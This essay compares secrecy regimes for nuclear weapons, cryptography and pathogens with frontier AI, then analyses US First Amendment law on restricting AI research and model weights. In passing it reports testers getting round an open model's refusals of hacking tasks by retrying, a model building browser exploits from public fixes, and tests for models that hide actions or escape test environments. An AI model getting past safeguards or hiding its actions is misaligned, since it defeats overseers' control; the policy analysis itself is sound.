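Congress made the secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about designing nuclear weapons, making the material for them or using that material to generate power became "restricted data" as soon as anyone produced it, inside the government or out, and stayed secret until officials released it. The law cut off most help even to Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Congress had to loosen the law in 1954 before private companies could build nuclear power stations.

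For anyone else who wanted a bomb, getting plutonium or enriched uranium was a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. But they didn't have to make any plutonium, which takes a reactor and a chemical plant. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Mark and Scher know of no widely publicised report that a group other than a government has one. They suggest that secrecy may deserve some indirect credit for this, but the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium seems a better explanation, because the Livermore physicists produced their design without secret information.

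### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the advanced research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical version, called RSA.

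The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried several ways to regain control of cryptography research. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such research might break the law on arms exports. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to discuss an encryption device he had tried to patent. After protests, it withdrew the order within months. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then pressed for review before publication. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which researchers could submit their papers but ignore any objections.

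In 1989 the National Security Agency objected to the publication of a cryptography paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. The voluntary review system could not stop somebody from passing a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented public-key cryptography first and had a version of RSA in 1973, but MIT's researchers found RSA independently four years later. By 1974 a team at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. It stayed secret until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM's secret probably lasted longer than GCHQ's partly because few people outside the agencies were trying to break modern ciphers in the 1970s.

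The government had more power over products than over papers, because American law treated encryption software as a munition. In the early 1990s companies could readily export only products with 40-bit keys, while their American customers could use 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computers.

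Foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread over the internet from 1991, and MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which people could take abroad. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American companies complained that the rules only shifted sales to their foreign competitors.

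The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department allowed exports of retail products of any strength after a single review, and let people publish source code if they notified the government. A lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had added to the pressure to loosen the rules.

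Export controls on encryption probably made foreign messages easier to read for some years, though the agencies that benefited don't publish what they learned. The controls also weakened security after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed to comply with them, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using those keys.

### Biology

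In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976.

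The biologists delayed experiments but did not hide any findings. The pause held for seven months, probably because the people who wanted to do the experiments had proposed it and expected it to end. The guidelines have lasted far longer, though they have been loosened repeatedly. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them, after almost 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and has less red tape for low-risk research.

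The rules that followed Asilomar got in the way of useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a military laboratory in England to get the level of containment the rules required. Its competitor Genentech built the gene chemically, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded first. Asilomar also didn't stop the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in a large biological weapons programme.

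Agreement broke down in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. The natural virus rarely infects people, but Evans and colleagues report that by 2016 it had killed 52 per cent of the 854 people with recorded cases. They add that the modified strains were less deadly, at least to ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details of the methods. It reversed its position in March 2012, with a 12 to 6 vote on the Dutch paper, after the researchers revised the papers and made a stronger case for their value to public health.

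Both papers appeared within about seven months of the original recommendation, and by then the leader of the Dutch team had also described the work at a conference. The board could only advise, so the final decision belonged to the authors and editors. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment for a year, but nobody found a workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. In 2016 the board was still calling attempts to develop one "to date unsuccessful", and it noted that the government could not force anyone to redact a paper it didn't own.

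### From papers to funding

The American government has since focused on restricting research that it funds. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, although officials let about half of the 21 affected projects continue. A stricter policy followed in May 2024. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that the policy vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments that needed review and put substantial new burdens on researchers.

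That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent more dangerous properties. The replacement came more than ten months late.

The United States Government (2026) issued the present rules, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July. They prohibit federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

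- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it harder to treat or detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher must assess its risks and benefits with a committee at the institution. A single national board then has about 90 days to advise the funder. The board can also audit up to a quarter of declarations that projects need no review. A researcher or university that breaks the rules may lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

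The rules leave large gaps. They don't prohibit privately funded experiments, though universities that take federal money must report such work each year. They also allow people to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as no foreign "entity of concern" takes part. On publication, they only suggest that journals consider a stricter review. The government therefore controls the step that requires money, samples and a laboratory, and leaves most knowledge unrestricted.

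SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the rules' vague wording will cause confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of this research, but he told a magazine that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The magazine's article, which the Chinese news site Huxiu republished in September, also reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended to impede researchers from doing or publishing their work.

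The clearest harm so far has been delay. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency wrote its own rules. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. A researcher whose project stopped in mid-2025 could wait more than a year and a half to learn whether it was dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Nobody can tell how many accidents, if any, these pauses prevented.

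### How AI compares

Restrictions on scientific knowledge lasted longest where outsiders needed scarce materials to reproduce the work, few groups had the required skill, inspectors could see the facilities, and the scientists agreed with the restrictions.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None beyond a computer | Samples of some agents | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
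| Capable groups | A few governments | A few agencies, then many universities | Many laboratories | A few leaders, with others months behind |
| Visible facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | None | Some specialised laboratories | Very large data centres, mainly for training |
| Agreement among scientists | Strong in wartime | Weak | Strong in 1975, divided since 2011 | Divided |

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer without the best chips is therefore at a real disadvantage in training. But chips are much more common than plutonium. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would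 require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied, so once a developer publishes them, everyone else can skip the training.

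The number of capable groups is small but growing. In March 2026, six companies were in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Two of them, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. Anthropic had 1,503 points and DeepSeek, the lowest of the six, had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time. That lead is much smaller than the one the United States had in nuclear weapons in 1945, though votes on ordinary questions may not reflect differences in hard tasks such as hacking.

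Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but not a small training run like the one that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In this respect, much alignment research resembles cryptography research in the 1970s, which required only a good idea and a computer.

AI researchers disagree about restriction. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for limits, while many companies support open weights. Szilard's colleagues, by contrast, had a common enemy, and many were refugees from it. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on a short pause with a clear purpose, and AI developers might manage something similar, but long-term secrecy would need much wider agreement than exists today.

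### How quickly AI abilities spread

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long only a few developers have a new ability. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026, across many kinds of task. In October, it measured a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports similar results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, the model performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing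 center, also found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking, but that its overall ability was closer to that of a model six months older.

Open models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not.

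Followers would need longer to catch up if they couldn't buy access to the leaders' products, read their papers or hire their staff, so the gap also doesn't measure how long a real secret would last. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The institute found few obstacles to misuse in the open models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

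Once AI can do a task, doing it quickly gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a fivefold to tenfold annual fall. Work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years at Epoch AI's rate, or $40 at the fivefold rate.

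These are the costs of running models. Training also gets cheaper, but more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would still cost about $11 million after two years if the price of computing power stayed the same, and few groups could afford that. Falling running costs matter most once somebody has released a model's weights, because those costs determine how many people can afford to use it.

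Cheap models may also make it harder to hide part of a finding. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox, which were public but had not yet reached users, to produce working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were, and the model worked out how to exploit them. If models can also work out the missing steps in scientific papers, leaving out a few steps of a method, as the biosecurity board wanted in 2011, will protect it for less time.

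### How long could a laboratory keep a method secret?

OpenAI has come close to testing whether an AI company can keep a method secret. In September 2024 it released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid its full reasoning from users and published little about its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and described its method in a paper. GCHQ's lead on RSA, by comparison, had lasted four years. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, and may already have been working on it. A method that nobody had seen in a product could therefore stay secret for longer.

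If an alignment method needs little computation, a reasonable guess is that secrecy would delay rivals by a few months once they know the method exists, though a single case can't support a precise estimate. That could be long enough to repair a flaw or warn other developers, but not to develop a vaccine. Secrecy also has a drawback that nuclear physicists didn't face, because other laboratories may be training powerful models without a safeguard that would have helped them. The export rules on encryption did similar damage by leaving foreign customers with weaker protection.

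Governments have a better chance of restricting the weights of the strongest models and the largest training runs, which depend on scarce chips and visible buildings. But a restriction in one country works only until a developer elsewhere catches up and publishes.

Researchers who decide to hold something back could follow the wartime practice of *Physical Review*. A conference could record the date of a sensitive submission, share the paper with the developers who need it, and publish it when the agreed period ends. The authors would keep their credit, which would remove one of the main reasons to publish at once.

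## What the law lets a government restrict

A conference can ask authors to withhold a paper, but if a government orders them to, courts can review the order. In the United States, the main obstacle to such an order is the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It restricts only government, so a company can still keep its employees' findings secret.

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order or rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two forms. A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, as when a judge orders a newspaper not to print an article. An administrative prior restraint, such as a permit or licence requirement, allows speech only after an official approves it. They expect courts to see a ban on publishing classified AI research as the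 classic form. A licence for releasing a model would be the administrative form, if courts treat the model as speech. The government could defend a licence by showing that its procedure was fair and quick, but to defend a ban it would have to show that publication would do terrible harm.

### The test for a ban on publication

In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Stewart was writing only for himself and one colleague, though Mark and Scher present his wording as the Court's test. The Court's short opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden, which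 leaves later judges some room to word the test differently.

The government would find Stewart's version very hard to meet for most AI research. A paper on a better training method does harm only if other people build something with it and then misuse it, so the harm is neither direct nor immediate. The government could more easily show that the damage was irreparable, since nobody can recall a published method. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided some evidence of that power, but the damage came from running a capable model, not from publishing a paper.

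Marking a finding "secret" doesn't stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still needed a court order to block their publication. The government can also prosecute people after they publish, though Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid such trials because they might have to reveal more secrets to win. A law that only punished people after publication would not be a prior restraint in the usual sense. But it would single out a subject, so judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

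### The hydrogen bomb article

The government did win one such case temporarily. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and unclassified sources, but the Atomic Energy Act still made the information secret. In *United States v. Progressive*, Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article.

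Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might still help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. This part of his reasoning would help a government that wanted to restrict AI research, because the usual complaint about a dual-use method is that it speeds up somebody else's work. But everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for an injunction, whereas no similar law covers AI.

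About six months later another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, and a district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a ban based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

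### Bernstein, and what a licence needs

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. (Mark and Scher mistakenly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) He wanted to publish a paper and the source code, the human-readable text of the program. The State Department told him that the export rules on encryption required a licence for both, and it dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued to challenge the rules.

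In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It helped his case that nobody could encrypt anything with the code as it stood, because he had left out a component that his encryption program, Snuffle, needed. The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

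The licence failed because of its procedure. The rules gave officials no clear criteria. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The judges compared this with three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in a 1965 case on film censorship:

- Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit.
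- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed.

If a court had treated access to a model as speech, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic would probably have failed this test, because it gave no details of the danger and had no end date.

The safeguard on proof also creates a problem for licensing that Mark and Scher don't resolve. They want developers to make a safety case before release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but one of their conditions for a valid licence is that the government must justify a refusal. If a judge applied that condition strictly, officials who were unsure whether a model was safe would have to allow its release.

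A licence would escape this difficulty if judges considered it content-neutral, meaning that it regulates how people communicate or what a product does, regardless of the ideas expressed. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the film-censorship safeguards. Mark and Scher take the decision to mean that a content-neutral licence needs no procedural safeguards. But the Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review.

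A test of whether a model hides its actions or breaks out of its test environment looks content-neutral. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a bioweapon concerns the content of its answers, so it might have to survive strict scrutiny, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes, and did not require proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think judges would accept a comparison with that case more readily for bioweapons than for loss of control over AI.

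Four months after Bernstein's victory, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Other judges may find the opinion's reasoning persuasive, but none has to follow it.

### Are algorithms and weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write them in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* similarly considers weights the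 easier of the two to regulate, because people can't read them.

Part of the argument about weights rests on a misreading of Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. The court expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence about how people used it to communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court presumed that the First Amendment does protect object code when programmers share it with one another.

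Alignment researchers could make a similar argument for some weights. Someone who publishes a model trained to deceive may be showing colleagues a result they can't fully examine any other way. Critics of regulation can also argue that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts can't be separated from its expression. Mark and Scher themselves think the Constitution probably protects text a person writes with a model's help. And a government can violate press freedom by burdening things that aren't speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

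The most important recent decision is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit and rejected the claim that all code is speech. The judges reasoned that a program doesn't count as speech just because it can teach somebody something, since robbing a bank is also a good way to teach bank robbery.

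Under this approach, a court looks at what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The company lost because it hadn't explained these things about its files. The same weights might therefore count as speech when one laboratory sends them to another for study, but as a product when a company sells access to them. Algorithms are less protected from restriction than Mark and Scher suggested, because the people who wrote them may have to show that the code is really used to exchange ideas.

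Lawyers disagree about which side gained. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection because it confirmed that code can be speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and argued that the appeals courts now disagree. In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026). This does not mean the Court will hear the case.

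A government can sometimes restrict code even when the code counts as speech. The defendant in *Corley* had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. For the same reason, a carefully written licensing requirement for releasing dangerous model weights would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The same reasoning could not support a ban on describing a method in a paper.

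### Why Congress would have to act

A president can't create a general licence for AI models by decree. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models is a major question, and they know of no agency with the necessary power. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* similarly concludes that Executive Order 14409 could not lawfully have made licences compulsory without a statute.

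Even with a new statute, an agency might act too slowly. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. An agency that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the final review is included. Open-weight developers might catch up with the models a rule was written for before the rule is issued.

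Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. This would save months, but the agency would still need clear standards for approving and refusing models, and those are hard to write quickly.

### What existing powers can reach

The Institute for Law & AI reviewed the laws a president could use in the meantime. It concluded that a president could use them to create parts of a licensing system, but not all of it.

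| Existing power | What the government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and safety tests | No clear power to stop a release or classify research |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send unpublished models or code abroad, or to share them with foreigners in the United States | Generally don't cover published software or research |
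| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Exempts "informational materials", which might include weights |
| Conditions on federal money | Require safety practices or reviews | Recipients can give up the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and seek audits or deletion of a model in a settlement | Designed for consumer protection, one case at a time |
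| Atomic Energy Act | Go to court to stop the disclosure of nuclear weapons information | Doesn't cover AI research in general |

The Defense Production Act is the most disputed of these. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from developers of powerful models. Mark and Scher point out that Congress meant the law to increase the supply of important goods, and they think it would be too risky a basis for blocking releases. The institute considers that objection legally dubious, at least when applied to the reporting requirement. Nobody challenged the requirement in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

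One section of the act has no expiry date and could help companies that want to slow down. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The institute suggests developers could use it to agree on safety standards or on how quickly to increase the size of training runs. Amodei has asked the government for help with this antitrust problem.

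Export controls work fastest, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. But they usually don't cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on, so the department can restrict a private model more easily than one its developer gives away. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but exempted open weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The exemption for published material spares the government most disputes over free speech, but it excludes open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

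### Research exemptions in Europe and China

The European Union and China protect research mainly by limiting what their AI laws cover. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems and models that people develop and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a deceptive model in its laboratory without needing permission under the Act. A company that later sells a product based on the research must follow the usual rules.

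The exemption is less complete for the largest developers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training, which may be before training ends. This rule does not require the company to ask permission. People who modify another developer's model have more freedom. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat them as the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. A change as small as the one that produced InstructGPT would be far below that threshold.

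China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Universities, companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt. A covered service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithm with the authorities.

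Chinese researchers may need approval under other rules, however. Research ethics measures that took effect in December 2023 require outside experts to review certain projects after the institution's own committee has reviewed them. These projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. An alignment project could fall into either group. Chinese courts also can't strike down a law for violating the constitution, so a researcher ordered not to publish couldn't challenge the order as Bernstein did.

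### A university team and its method

Suppose the American university team that found a cheap way to expose weaknesses in language models wants to publish a paper, a program that carries out the attack, and the weights of an open model it altered during the research. As before, developers would finish their repairs on day 17, two weeks after attackers were ready. The government wants the team to wait.

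No federal law requires the team to submit the paper for approval, so the government would have to ask a judge to block publication. Its case would be stronger than it is for most alignment research because the harm could begin within days, but it would still have to show that criminals were likely to use the method and that the damage would be severe. A judge would probably refuse a permanent ban and might hesitate even over a short one. But a temporary order could give the government most of what it wanted, even if it later lost the case. Such orders kept the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks before the newspaper won, and two weeks is as long as these developers need.

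The program has weaker protection than the paper. If the team prints a few lines of it to explain the method, that is similar to what Bernstein did. If it releases a finished tool that anybody can run without reading the code, a court could decide that the tool is not speech, or that what the tool does justifies a law against distributing it. The team could strengthen its position by leaving out a component, as Bernstein did, and keeping evidence that other researchers read and discuss the code.

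The weights are the easiest for Congress to regulate, but the team currently needs no general licence to release them. Export rules probably would not apply either, because the team is giving the weights to everyone. The same rules usually exempt university research intended for publication, so foreign students could work on the project. That could change if a company gave the team a private model subject to an export licence.

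A federal grant gives the government more influence. It can refuse to fund a project or make a safety review a condition of funding. It has less power over what the researchers publish. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University, which had rejected a contract clause requiring its scientists to get the government's permission before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government can't use a funding condition to dictate what a recipient says outside the programme it pays for. An agency that wanted a 17-day delay would face less legal risk if it wrote a short, fixed waiting period into the grant from the start.

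The team might have accepted stricter limits without government involvement. If it found the weakness while testing a company's unreleased model, its access agreement might let the company remove confidential details from the paper. The First Amendment wouldn't help the team, because the agreement is a private contract.
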